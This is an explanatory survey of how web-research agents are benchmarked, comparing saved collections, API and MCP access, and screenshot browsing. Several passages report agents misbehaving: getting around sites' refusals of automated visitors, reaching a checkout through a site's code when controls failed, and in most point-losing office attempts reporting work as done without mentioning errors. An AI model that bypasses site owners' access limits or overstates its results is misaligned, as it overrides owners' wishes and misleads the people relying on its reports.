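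A question could fail even if the collection contained its answer. One BrowseComp-Plus question asks who wrote a letter that a magazine article quoted, and identifies the magazine partly by its editor's great-aunt. An auditing agent found documents about the great-aunt and the letter, but none that named the magazine, so it marked three of the question's seven conditions as only partly supported.

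The first version, in August 2026, had 57 questions. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on them in the same harnesses as before:

| Harness | 830 questions, 100,195 documents | 57 questions, 553 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenResearcher | 91.5% | 56.1% |
| CORE | 94.9% | 68.4% |

The two sets of questions differ, and one has only 57 questions (68.4% is 39 right answers), so the exact size of the drop means little. But the questions themselves are unlikely to explain it. Each of the 57 has about 117 relevant documents in ClimbMix, counting duplicates, compared with 6.1 evidence documents per question in the original. The difficulty is that the relevant documents are spread much more thinly, at about one in 4.7 million documents instead of one in 16,000. The gap between the two best harnesses also grew from 3.5 points to 12.3, so a small collection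 may hide differences between agents that would matter in a collection closer to the size of the web.

In October, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues released a larger version with 423 questions, including some from HotpotQA and DeepSearchQA. It has 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions because they now allowed small repairs, such as rewording a question or removing a clue. They changed 43 of the 80. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 correctly when searching with BM25 and 52.5% without search, so much of its score may not come from searching.

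They also repeated the test in which the model is given the evidence. Sol missed 34 of the 423 questions when it had to search, but got 32 of those right when it was given the supporting documents. So search was still the weak point for Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4.1. As Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out, though, the test can't show whether Sol never found the evidence or found it and misread it.

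The selection problem remains at a larger scale. Fewer than one in ten BrowseComp-Plus questions made it into the new collection. The agents that looked for evidence used BM25, so they could miss a document in the collection that used different words, and a question could be excluded for that reason alone. The remaining questions probably suit keyword search better than the excluded ones. Any fixed collection has some version of this bias, because testers can include a question only after a person or program has found its evidence.

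### From a saved collection back to the live web

Some of the best evidence on whether skills carry over from a saved collection to the live web comes from training agents. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained a small research agent entirely in simulated search environments, according to its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, having them attempt many questions and reinforcing whatever led to right answers. One attempt can take hundreds of searches, so training on the live web is slow and expensive.

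*DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) built its own collections instead. An agent explored a set of documents from a few starting points, then wrote questions about what it found and a way to check the answers. The system then predicted which queries a future agent would try, ran them on the web once, and saved the pages. BrowseComp-Plus gathered its distractors in a similar way.

In tests on the live web, the model scored 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training with live search and 38.2% after training on the saved collections. Searches for training on the saved collections cost $17.52, compared with $4,548 for live search, and the agent waited 0.8 seconds per attempt for search results instead of 186. Chen and colleagues conclude that there was no gap between simulated and live training, although earlier work had found one. The contents of the collection seem to matter, since an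 agent they trained on the same questions with a fixed collection such as Wikipedia did worse.

This result means that an agent can learn to search on saved pages and then do it on the live web, which is reassuring for people who test agents on fixed collections. It doesn't tell us whether the agent with the best score on a fixed collection would also come first on the live web. The reversal between Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reason for doubt, because moving to a live search service also changes the retriever.

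*VideoResearchAgent* (2026), which trains agents to find videos, is more critical of simulation. It argues that a simulated search is always cleaner than the real one, so an agent learns to trust the top result without checking it and never learns to recover from a failed search. The paper's training method randomly changes the search conditions for each query, to prepare the agent for a web where relevant videos may be missing or ranked too low.

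Chen and colleagues found that agents they trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and then did better on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. Testers could run each agent with both a good retriever and a poor one to see how much its score depends on getting good results from the first search.

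## Text and API access to websites

After a search tool finds a promising page, the agent can read the page's text, work through its underlying code, or request the data directly through the website's API. None of these methods involves looking at the page as a person would.

### What the agent sends and what it gets back

With text access, the agent relies on a page reader to fetch each page as text. Websites send their pages as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, so the reader first has to strip out markup, menus and scripts. Some sites will send a clean version in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, if the request asks for it. Jesus and Morrison of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, report in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* that this uses up to 80% fewer tokens in some cases. Cloudflare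 found that only three of the seven agents it tested in February 2026 asked for Markdown by default.

An agent can also work with the structure of a page. Raw HTML contains all of that structure but is very long, so some harnesses supply the accessibility tree instead, an outline that browsers produce for the screen-reading software that blind people use. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes it as a list of roles, labels and identifiers. For the history society's page about Skellan Point, part of it might look like this:

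```
[12] heading "The great storm"
[13] link "Rebuilding the tower"
[14] textbox "Search this site"
```

The agent replies with an action such as "click 13", software performs the click in a real browser, and the agent receives an outline of the next page. This method is between text access and graphical browsing because the agent clicks and types but reads text instead of screenshots.

With API access, the agent sends a request to a fixed address and gets back only the data, usually in JSON, a format that labels each value. If the coastal authority in the Marrow Sisters example had an API, the agent might send

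```
GET /api/lighthouses/skellan-point
```

and receive

```
{"name": "Skellan Point", "rebuilt": true, "designer": "Tobias Arkle"}
```

An agent usually has to read documentation to learn which API endpoints a site has. An endpoint is an address that performs one operation. Song and colleagues gave their agents the full documentation for sites with fewer than 100 endpoints. For larger sites, the agents got a one-line description of each endpoint and a tool for looking up the details.

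Sites design their APIs differently. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), gives agents one standard way to find and call tools. A site's MCP server lists each tool with its description and required inputs, and the agent calls a tool by name. In a sample request from Model Context Protocol (2026), the agent calls the "search" tool with the input "otters". The protocol doesn't standardize the data that tools return, so two shops may label the same price differently.

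NLWeb builds on MCP and removes much of that variation. Each site offers a single "ask" tool that takes a question in ordinary language, such as "laptops under $1000 with 16GB RAM". The site searches its own index and replies in JSON with labels from schema.org, a vocabulary many websites share.

With WebMCP, a web page registers tools with the browser, so an agent working in that browser can, for example, call a product search directly instead of looking for the search box. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft, not an official web standard, and Chrome's *Intent to Experiment* describes a trial planned for versions 149 to 156, before a general release.

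When a benchmark grades only the final answer, the agent can use any of these methods. "Hartsmere" is correct whether the agent read an obituary as text, called an API or clicked through a newspaper's website. An agent can therefore score well on BrowseComp without opening a browser, as the agents that searched the saved pages of BrowseComp-Plus did. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates phones, computers and browsers. It lists BrowseComp among its search tests and reports browser control separately, on a benchmark called WebArena, where the model scored 73.6% and people scored 78.2%.

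### The same tasks through different interfaces

WebArena's tasks take place on working copies of five kinds of website: the code-hosting site GitLab, a map service, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a forum resembling Reddit. Depending on the task, the software checks the agent's answer, the state of the site afterwards (such as whether the right item is in the cart) or the address of the page where the agent stopped. The first two checks work for any kind of agent, so Song and colleagues could use them to compare browsing with API calls in October 2024.

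"Beyond Browsing: API-Based Web Agents" compares three agents built on GPT-4o. The browsing agent read accessibility trees and clicked, the API agent wrote Python code that called the sites' APIs, and the hybrid agent could choose either method at each step. One task was to count the commits (saved changes) that the user SaptakS had made to a GitLab project. The browsing agent scrolled through other people's commits until it reached its 15-step limit, then answered zero. The API agent downloaded the list of commits and counted the matching entries with three lines of code.

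| Website | API endpoints | Browsing agent | API agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Several sites at once | – | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | – | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

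API access helped most on GitLab and the map, where the API covered nearly everything the tasks required. The forum's API originally had only 18 endpoints and no way to vote on a post. Song and colleagues wrote 13 more endpoints, modelled on the real Reddit, and the API agent's score rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. They also read 100 tasks and judged that an agent limited to APIs could not complete 50 of them. The API agent solved 33 of the other 50.

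The hybrid agent's advantage came from tasks that needed both methods. To delete a product's negative reviews, for example, it found the product through the API and then deleted the reviews in the browser, because the API had no way to handle them. It could also choose the wrong method. When asked to find the email address of a project's most frequent contributor, it browsed until it ran out of steps, while the API agent needed only one call.

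The 14-point gap between the API agent and the browsing agent depends partly on which browsing agent Song and colleagues used. They also list scores for other systems, including 35.5% for a browsing agent that reused its past workflows. So the best browsing agents of 2024 already beat the API agent, and only the hybrid scored higher than they did.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared more interfaces in November 2025. They set up four simulated online shops with 4,421 real product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor or buying an item. One agent worked through the shops' pages by accessibility tree. Another searched a single index of text from all four shops and never visited them. The other two used MCP and NLWeb. Each ran with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and these are the averages:

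| Interface | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML pages | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Search index | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The agents using the three alternatives to HTML averaged 0.76, nine points higher than the HTML agent. On the search tasks alone, the HTML agent used 3.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as the index and NLWeb agents. It took about 23 steps per task, many of them to move between pages and fill in forms.

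The accuracy gap is harder to interpret than the cost gap because the experiment changed the retriever along with the interface. The HTML agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box, while the other three agents had a retriever that matches texts by meaning, as Qwen3-Embedding-8B does. A better retriever alone can add many points to a score. The gap also depended on the task. When the request named an exact product, the other agents scored 0.90 or more and the HTML agent scored 0.77. For vague requests, such as one for compact keyboards suited to working remotely with a laptop, the HTML agent scored 0.63, ahead of the index agent (0.61) and the MCP agent (0.59).

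Newer models have nearly closed the accuracy gap. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in GitLab and two business systems, ServiceNow for IT support and ERPNext for accounts and stock. One agent operated a browser, receiving both accessibility trees and screenshots. Another had a command line and wrote its own API requests, with no documentation. The third could use only the tools of existing open-source MCP servers. The table gives the share of tasks each completed and the average cost per task:

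| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Own API requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

For three of the four models, the browser and the API were about equally accurate, but the browser cost two to eight times as much.

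The poor MCP results have more to do with those particular tools than with the protocol. The ServiceNow server offered 83 narrow tools, and agents using them completed fewer than one task in five because many tasks needed something none of the tools could do. ERPNext's server had seven general tools for creating, reading, changing and deleting any kind of record, and agents completed more than half the tasks with them. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the whole set with one general tool for sending API requests, nearly all the gap disappeared.

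All three studies told the agent which website to use. In a multi-hop question, finding the right website takes most of the effort, and a site's API can't help until the agent has found the site. The closest match to a typical BrowseComp harness is Steiner and colleagues' index agent, which searched text from several sites at once. It was the most accurate and the fastest of the four agents.

### The case for leaving out the browser

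Accuracy alone is a weaker argument for API access than it was in 2024. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave Gemini models the same operations through a screen and through an API, and the scores differed by at most four points in either direction. The tasks, such as navigating a simulated building, did not involve websites. On 440 desktop tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), the best screen-based agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%, but the two ran on different models.

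Cost and speed are better arguments for using the API. At the prices Bechard and colleagues measured, running all 729 tasks once with Sonnet 4.6 costs about $2,400 through the browser and about $410 through the API. Testers pay the difference again for each model they compare and each run they repeat to see how much the score varies.

Text and API access also make a test easier to repeat. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) argues that browser agents are brittle because a click has almost no meaning of its own. On an airline's site, a click might open the departure-date calendar, and the agent has to string together many such steps, each dependent on what is on the page. The purpose of an API request is explicit. Testers can also save the reply and give the next agent exactly the same data. A fixed collection such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus works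 because a page reader returns text that is easy to store, whereas WebArena required building working copies of whole websites.

The last argument for official APIs is that they give site owners more control over agents. An owner can give each caller a key, limit how often it calls and cut it off if it misuses the API. A browser agent is harder to control because it looks much like any other visitor.

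### Sites with no API, or half of one

Most websites don't offer agents text or API access. Song and colleagues gave Amazon as an example of a site with no API for shopping. In April 2026, Jesus and Morrison reported a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding categories such as ad servers. Only 3.9% of sites would send Markdown on request, and fewer than 15 sites had published an API catalogue or an MCP server card, files that list the interfaces a site offers agents. Many more sites have APIs that they don't list this way, but an agent would have no standard place to look for them.

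Even a good API can lack functions that the website offers. One group of ServiceNow tasks required an administrator to act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. The API agent found what looked like the right endpoint and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature relied on data stored in the browser. *GUI vs. CLI* similarly found that command-line agents for desktop software are limited by how much their tools cover.

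Supporters of API access reply that an agent can use the API where there is one and a browser everywhere else. Bechard and colleagues tried this on the 330 ServiceNow tasks. With Sonnet 4.6, the API agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent missed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the API agent missed. Choosing the right method every time would have scored 89.1%, but the hybrid agent scored 72.1%, slightly worse than either method alone. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, although it was instructed to prefer the command line for handling data. When it had to filter a list, it often made 30 to 50 browser calls and hit its limit, while the API agent needed only a few requests. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid agent chose better and scored 83.0%, the best result of any agent on those tasks. A hybrid agent's score therefore depends partly on how well the model chooses its tools, which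 makes it harder to compare with other scores.

MCP and NLWeb also require each site owner to set up and maintain something new, while a site's ordinary pages already exist. To make this easier, Cloudflare is previewing a switch that lets an owner turn on WebMCP without code, as Rowe describes in *Give any website a WebMCP interface*. For now, the switch adds tools that read the origin data attached to images and passes on any tools from the site's own MCP server, so a site without such a server gains little.

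Agents can do some of the work of finding out how an API works. Song and colleagues had to collect or write the API documentation by hand, with help from GPT-4o. By 2026, Bechard and colleagues' agents could work out most of what they needed by sending requests and reading the errors. When Sonnet 4.6 could also save notes for later tasks, its average cost on ServiceNow fell from $0.78 to $0.44 and its success rate rose by 3.4 points. It saved only two notes about GitLab, whose API it seems to have learned well in training.

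### Using interfaces that sites never published

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) proposes another answer to the shortage of APIs, which is for agents to call websites' internal ones directly. Modern web pages often use these APIs, which have no public documentation, to fetch new data from the site's servers when someone clicks. The paper's tool, Unbrowse, records network traffic while an agent browses and identifies the requests that returned useful data. It adds a description of those requests to a shared index so that other agents can send them without opening the page. If a stored request fails, the tool goes back to the browser and learns the new one.

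In a test of Unbrowse on 94 domains, requests already in its index took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for browser automation. Tham, the lead author, works for the company behind Unbrowse, and the test compared speed on equivalent lookups but did not measure whether agents answered more questions correctly. The speedup applies only to sites that somebody has already explored, and the page needed to answer a BrowseComp question may be one that hardly anyone visits.

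Website owners can change an internal API at any time, since they never promised outsiders that it would stay the same. Tham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their software tests stored requests every six hours and flags any whose responses have changed.

Whether Unbrowse needs site owners' permission is harder to settle. It learns requests from ordinary browsing without waiting for owners to agree, although the proposal lets owners who opt in collect a fee on each call. In Unbrowse's defense, a browser sends the same requests whenever a person uses the site. But the owner built those requests for the site's own pages, and a program that calls them directly skips everything else on the pages, including advertisements that may pay for the data.

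According to Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), many site owners block anything that looks automated, or make it pass a CAPTCHA, because they often can't tell a useful agent from a harmful scraper. The alternative has been to run a system of keys and logins, which is too much work for most small sites. Their paper, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, proposes a short file in which an owner lists what agents may do. The file could bar agents from clicking certain buttons, limit them to ten posts an hour, require a person's approval before they follow links, or give the address of an API to use instead.

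The file would depend on agents choosing to obey it, just as robots.txt does. Websites have used robots.txt since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Marro and colleagues note that the large search companies mostly respect it, while data scrapers often ignore it. Jesus and Morrison found robots.txt on 78% of the sites they scanned, but only 4% had used it to state whether AI systems may use their content.

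On a live-web benchmark, two agents may score differently partly because of how they treat websites' rules on automated access. An agent that stops when a site refuses automated visitors may miss the page it needs. If the benchmark grades only answers, an agent that gets around the block and finds the answer gets the point, even though it ignored the site owner's refusal.

### What a page reader drops

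A page reader returns only the text of a page and doesn't indicate what it left out. If the history society's page gave the engineer's name only in a photograph of a plaque, the agent would receive the page's text with no sign that it had missed the name. It would probably conclude that the page didn't help and keep searching.

Layout can carry information too. Jesus and Morrison give the example of Cloudflare's documentation for an old version of its Wrangler software. People see a large banner marking the version as out of date, but a program that collects the text may miss that context, and a model that learned from the text could recommend the old commands.

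The usual reply is to add tools for images and files, which a harness for GAIA needs anyway. There is also some evidence that showing the agent the page doesn't always help. Steiner and colleagues gave their HTML agent no screenshots because adding them had lowered its scores in earlier tests on the same shops. In ServiceNow, 40 of the tasks asked for values shown in dashboard charts. The browser agent could read these values off the charts, while the API agent had to recalculate them from the underlying records and risked small rounding differences, but the browser agent scored no better.

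GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when given the evidence as text. This doesn't show that text is enough for BrowseComp as a whole, because BrowseComp-Plus includes only questions that could be answered from saved text pages.

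## Graphical browsing by screenshot and click

Graphical browsing lets an agent read content that a page reader omits, such as a plaque in a photograph or a warning banner, and use sites that have no interface for programs. Benchmark designers disagree about whether a test of web research should require it.

### From screenshot to click

Each turn begins with a screenshot. The model returns an action, often a click at a pixel position, and the harness carries it out and takes a new screenshot. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) illustrates this with a spreadsheet of office supplies, where the task is to enter the June total in cell C5. The agent sees 130, 52 and 18 in the column above, clicks at the point (210, 237), types 200 and presses Enter.

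An agent that browses by screenshot and click can fail where a text agent wouldn't. It might misread 52 as 62, or read every figure correctly and then click one row too low. Researchers call the skill of matching a target to a point on the screen "grounding".

The harness also determines how many old screenshots the model keeps. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), where agents look for planted faults in user interfaces, a simple harness keeps the three most recent, along with the agent's notes and the pages it has visited. The benchmark gives agents neither the page's code nor its accessibility tree, on the grounds that a structured version of the page may not be available.

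### What text access misses

A page reader can also miss ordinary text. Many pages load part of their content with JavaScript, which runs only after a browser has opened the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested the page fetchers behind three AI search tools and found that none of them retrieved text supplied only through JavaScript. xAI's fetcher also returned nothing beyond the first half megabyte of a long page. *Needle in the Web* (2025) found that open-source agents with simple HTML extraction often failed to get the content of heavily visited sites, including CNN.

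An agent can recover much of this text by running a real browser, without looking at screenshots. In *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide the web's information into static, which a single page load delivers, and dynamic, which appears only after something happens in the browser. Search and page reading cover the static part. To reach the rest, they added a tool that clicks elements and one that types into forms, both of which return their results as text. Their larger model scored 31.6% on BrowseComp, while the best open agent they list with only search and page reading scored 24.4%. The two agents also had different training, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

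A browser can also give an agent too much text. Li, Wu and colleagues note that a single page can exceed 64,000 tokens. With a standard set of browser tools, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered 46.6% of a set of GAIA questions. With only their four tools and a step that passed on just the passages relevant to its current goal, the same model answered 73.8%.

Specialist databases are harder, because the answer may not be on any page until someone sets the controls correctly. For example, an air-quality archive might open on this month's national averages, so a visitor looking for the worst hour at one station in 2019 would have to select the station, the year and the hourly view. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind, using public sources such as environmental records, official statistics and scholarly archives. Among the eight command-line agents and three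 commercial research products tested, the best reached an F1 of 66% on individual items, and the worst 15%.

In 156 failed attempts by the command-line agents, the agent drifted to the wrong scope in 37%, applied the wrong criterion in 28%, and went wrong in composing the final answer in only 10%. The agent was often on a relevant website with the wrong settings. The benchmark left out agents built to operate browsers, so it didn't test whether seeing the filters would have helped.

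Information on the web sometimes exists only as an image. Some web applications draw their interface on a canvas, an area that a script paints pixel by pixel, so the page's code contains no text for the numbers on display. Office for the web draws much of its interface this way. A page reader also gets little or nothing from scanned documents, charts published as pictures and frames of a video. To read any of these, an agent needs a model that understands images, but it doesn't always need a browser, since a tool can download a picture and pass it to the model.

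### Should a browsing test require a browser?

One argument for graphical browsing is realism. Song and colleagues point out that nearly all websites serve people through pages designed for humans. If an agent can pass a "browsing" test without opening a browser, its score may be weak evidence of how it would do on an ordinary website. *BrowserAgent* (2025) makes a related case for research agents that scroll through pages themselves, because existing agents depend heavily on outside page-reading services and larger models.

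Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) adds that test scores mislead when agents avoid the interface. According to the essay, earlier benchmarks mostly offered static settings with clean text versions and a small set of actions, so agents that did well on them still struggled with messy real software. The essay is from July and its scores are out of date, but a newer model could avoid the interface just as easily.

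The strength of this argument depends on the task. An agent asked to book a hotel room has to operate the hotel's website. For a factual question, requiring a browser makes the test more like human research but doesn't make the answer more useful.

### Online-Mind2Web and the search-engine shortcut

Even a benchmark meant to test navigation may not require it. WebVoyager sets tasks on 15 live websites, and by early 2025 some developers reported success rates close to 90%. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that the tasks were too easy and built a deliberately crude agent to check. It wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer without using the website any further. It succeeded on 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks.

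Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, such as finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Many came from an older dataset, Mind2Web. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of its tasks, 47% had become invalid or had outdated reference solutions, mostly because live websites change quickly. The new benchmark leaves out websites with strong protection against bots. The crude search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 new tasks, including nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

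Harder tasks didn't fully eliminate the shortcut, so Xue and colleagues also started each agent on a given website and told it not to use Google. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that runs the leaderboard, keeps a version of this rule. An agent that starts from a search engine may end up on a different website where the same task is easier or harder, making its score not comparable with the others.

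People judged every attempt in the first round. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%, while four other agents scored between 28% and 31%. Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 58% of Operator's errors. Operator could see the controls on the page, but it still made the same kind of mistake as the command-line agents in *SGR-BENCH*.

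Scores have since risen a long way. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, reports 97% for the agent sold by his company, Browser Use. He says the biggest improvement came from letting it write Python code that parses a page's HTML, in addition to clicking and typing. The ban on Google doesn't cover this method. The company also replaced the original automatic judge, which relied on screenshots and could treat data the agent had extracted with code as invented. The 97% and Operator's 61% therefore come from the same tasks but different judges, and the newer agent read pages partly through their code.

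Later benchmarks try to close these routes. *GUITAR-Bench* withholds the page's code. For *SGR-BENCH*, reviewers checked each question for a ready-made answer page or an identifier that would let an agent skip the filters. The team revised or removed the questions that failed. *WebPageBench* (2026) builds the check into the web page, which records each event as the agent uses it. The grader judges success from those records and applies the same rules to agents that see only screenshots and agents that read code. Testers can also change one control while keeping the task the same, for example by replacing a calendar with a text box. If the agent then fails, the control is the likely reason.

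A grader that checks only the end result can miss a workaround. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes an agent that struggled with a pop-up and unresponsive buttons on a travel site, then gave up on the visible controls and reached the checkout page by working through the site's code. The final screen showed the right booking. Whether that should count as a success depends on what the tester wants to measure, but a real site owner might well object.

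### BrowseComp-V3: searching with pictures

Another group of benchmarks keeps BrowseComp's long searches but puts some of the evidence in images. Suppose the Marrow Sisters question came with a photograph of the album cover in place of the words "has a lighthouse on its cover". The agent would have to identify the lighthouse, perhaps by cropping the picture to the tower and searching for similar images.

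A reverse image search, which finds web pages containing a given picture, offers a shortcut here too. If it returned the record dealer's listing, which names Skellan Point, the agent could answer the rest of the question with a text search. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) criticizes an early benchmark, MMSearch, for allowing this shortcut. It also objects that some later benchmarks hide key evidence in videos or special files that agents can't access with their tools.

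*BrowseComp-V3* (2026) tries to avoid both problems. It has 300 questions with 383 images. Important evidence appears in both text and images at several points in the search, so identifying the first image isn't enough. Some questions depend on one region of an image, others require combining several regions, and the hardest require comparing different images. All the evidence must be findable with public search tools. The annotators recorded how they reached each answer, other people repeated their steps, and the team then used strong models to remove easy questions.

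They also split each question into sub-goals, the intermediate facts that a solver has to establish. The process score is the fraction of required sub-goals that the agent reaches. An agent that identifies the lighthouse and the engineer but not his birthplace would get a process score of two out of three and no credit for the answer.

People with PhD-level expertise, working in a normal browser for up to 30 minutes per question, answered 68.0% correctly. The models used OmniSeeker, a harness with text search, a page reader, image search, reverse image search and a cropping tool:

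| | Correct, no tools | Correct, OmniSeeker | Process score, no tools | Process score, OmniSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.0% | 36.0% | 25.0% | 57.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 9.0% | 33.7% | 34.7% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.3% | 26.0% | 29.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.0% | 23.7% | 40.8% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.0% | 22.7% | 25.7% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking on OpenAI's own website scored highest, at 39.1%. These models date from around the start of 2026 and several generations have followed, so the gap to human performance is probably smaller now.

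GPT-5.2 reached well over half of the sub-goals but answered only about a third of the questions, as you would expect if one missed step in a long chain leads to a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash met 41% of the sub-goals without tools, so the process score also reflects what a model remembers or can tell from the picture it was given.

*BrowseComp-V3* classified the errors of four models and found that the most common were misreading images and failing to find the right part of them. The stronger closed models made these errors much less often, and their main limit was planning a long search.

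Despite its name, the benchmark doesn't test graphical browsing. OmniSeeker doesn't use a mouse, and its page reader returns text. Only the people used a browser. The benchmark shows that an agent's search can depend heavily on images even when the agent has no browser, which weakens the case for treating using visual evidence and controlling a mouse as one skill.

### Fifty-two office tasks in a browser

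Testers now have much less reason to worry that a graphical test of the best models will mostly measure how well they click, given results that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis published on 8 December 2026. Until recently, that worry was reasonable.

The firm wrote 52 tasks in which an agent receives a short brief and some files, then edits the files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent sees only screenshots and can't open the files directly or read the accessibility tree. It has 15 browser tools, built on Browser Use's software, for actions such as clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs, plus one tool that runs several actions together and one that ends the task. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and all have a two-hour limit. At the end, a program that doesn't use a model checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

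GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. They lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50, the four scored between 99.5% and 100%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, including revising them until a model failed, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. So the firm published its findings instead of launching a benchmark.

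It then gave the models the same briefs and files without a browser, and let them run code, view an image and finish. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, at between a third and a half of the cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On 25 longer banking tasks, code was about 80% cheaper for Terra and about 90% cheaper for GPT-6 Luna. This fits the earlier comparisons of browsers with APIs on business software.

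Five models, including Terra, Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the losses came from misreading the screen, which caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points in each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Running the task again often didn't help. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

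The agents also rarely mentioned that anything might be wrong. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. Many of the errors may have been small, since the graders gave partial credit.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five other benchmarks had marked as failures, and found a somewhat different pattern of errors. About 15% of the attempts had been wrongly marked, because the grader had rejected valid work or the task itself was broken. Among the real failures, errors in planning and in checking the work outnumbered errors in carrying out actions. The tasks covered websites, business workflows and desktop software, and many left more to plan than an office brief does. But both studies suggest that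 clicking is no longer the main obstacle and that agents are poor at checking their own work.

The office results show that a strong agent can operate a complicated interface from pictures alone, even one drawn on a canvas. They are very little evidence of how well it finds information, because each task comes with the files it needs. The agent never has to decide which website to trust or which of two men called Tobias Arkle designed the lighthouse. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase benchmark is closer to web research, since its projects are spread over thousands of emails, messages and data files. When it launched in June 2026, the best model met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the office score, which allows partial credit, and newer models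 have come out since. Still, strong agents had far more trouble putting scattered information together than they now have with operating Excel.

Misreading probably matters more in research than in office work. An office agent that gets one cell in fifty wrong loses a fiftieth of the points, but a research agent that misreads a date in a scanned register may follow the wrong person for the rest of the search and get the question wrong.

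### Testing the two skills separately

Many developers reply to the argument from realism that graphical skill deserves its own test. If a question requires both a long search and a difficult interface, the tester can't easily tell which one caused a wrong answer. *WebPageBench* similarly criticizes ordinary browser benchmarks because their overall scores don't distinguish a misunderstood task from trouble with the controls. Li, Wu and colleagues left images out of their browser so that they could measure the effect of their tools separately from the model's visual ability. Xue and colleagues banned the search engine to test navigation on its own.

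This reply is weak because some research needs both skills at once. To answer a question from the air-quality archive, an agent has to discover that the archive exists and then set its filters. An agent could score well on a search test of static pages and on an interface test that gives it the right website, and still fail at this task. The agent also has to recognize when text isn't enough. In the *InfoSeeker* (2026) harness, one part of the system searches first and recommends a browser for pages with dynamic content or a login wall. Neither separate test measures whether an agent switches at the right moment, and the mixed results of hybrid agents on business software suggest that this skill can't be taken for granted.

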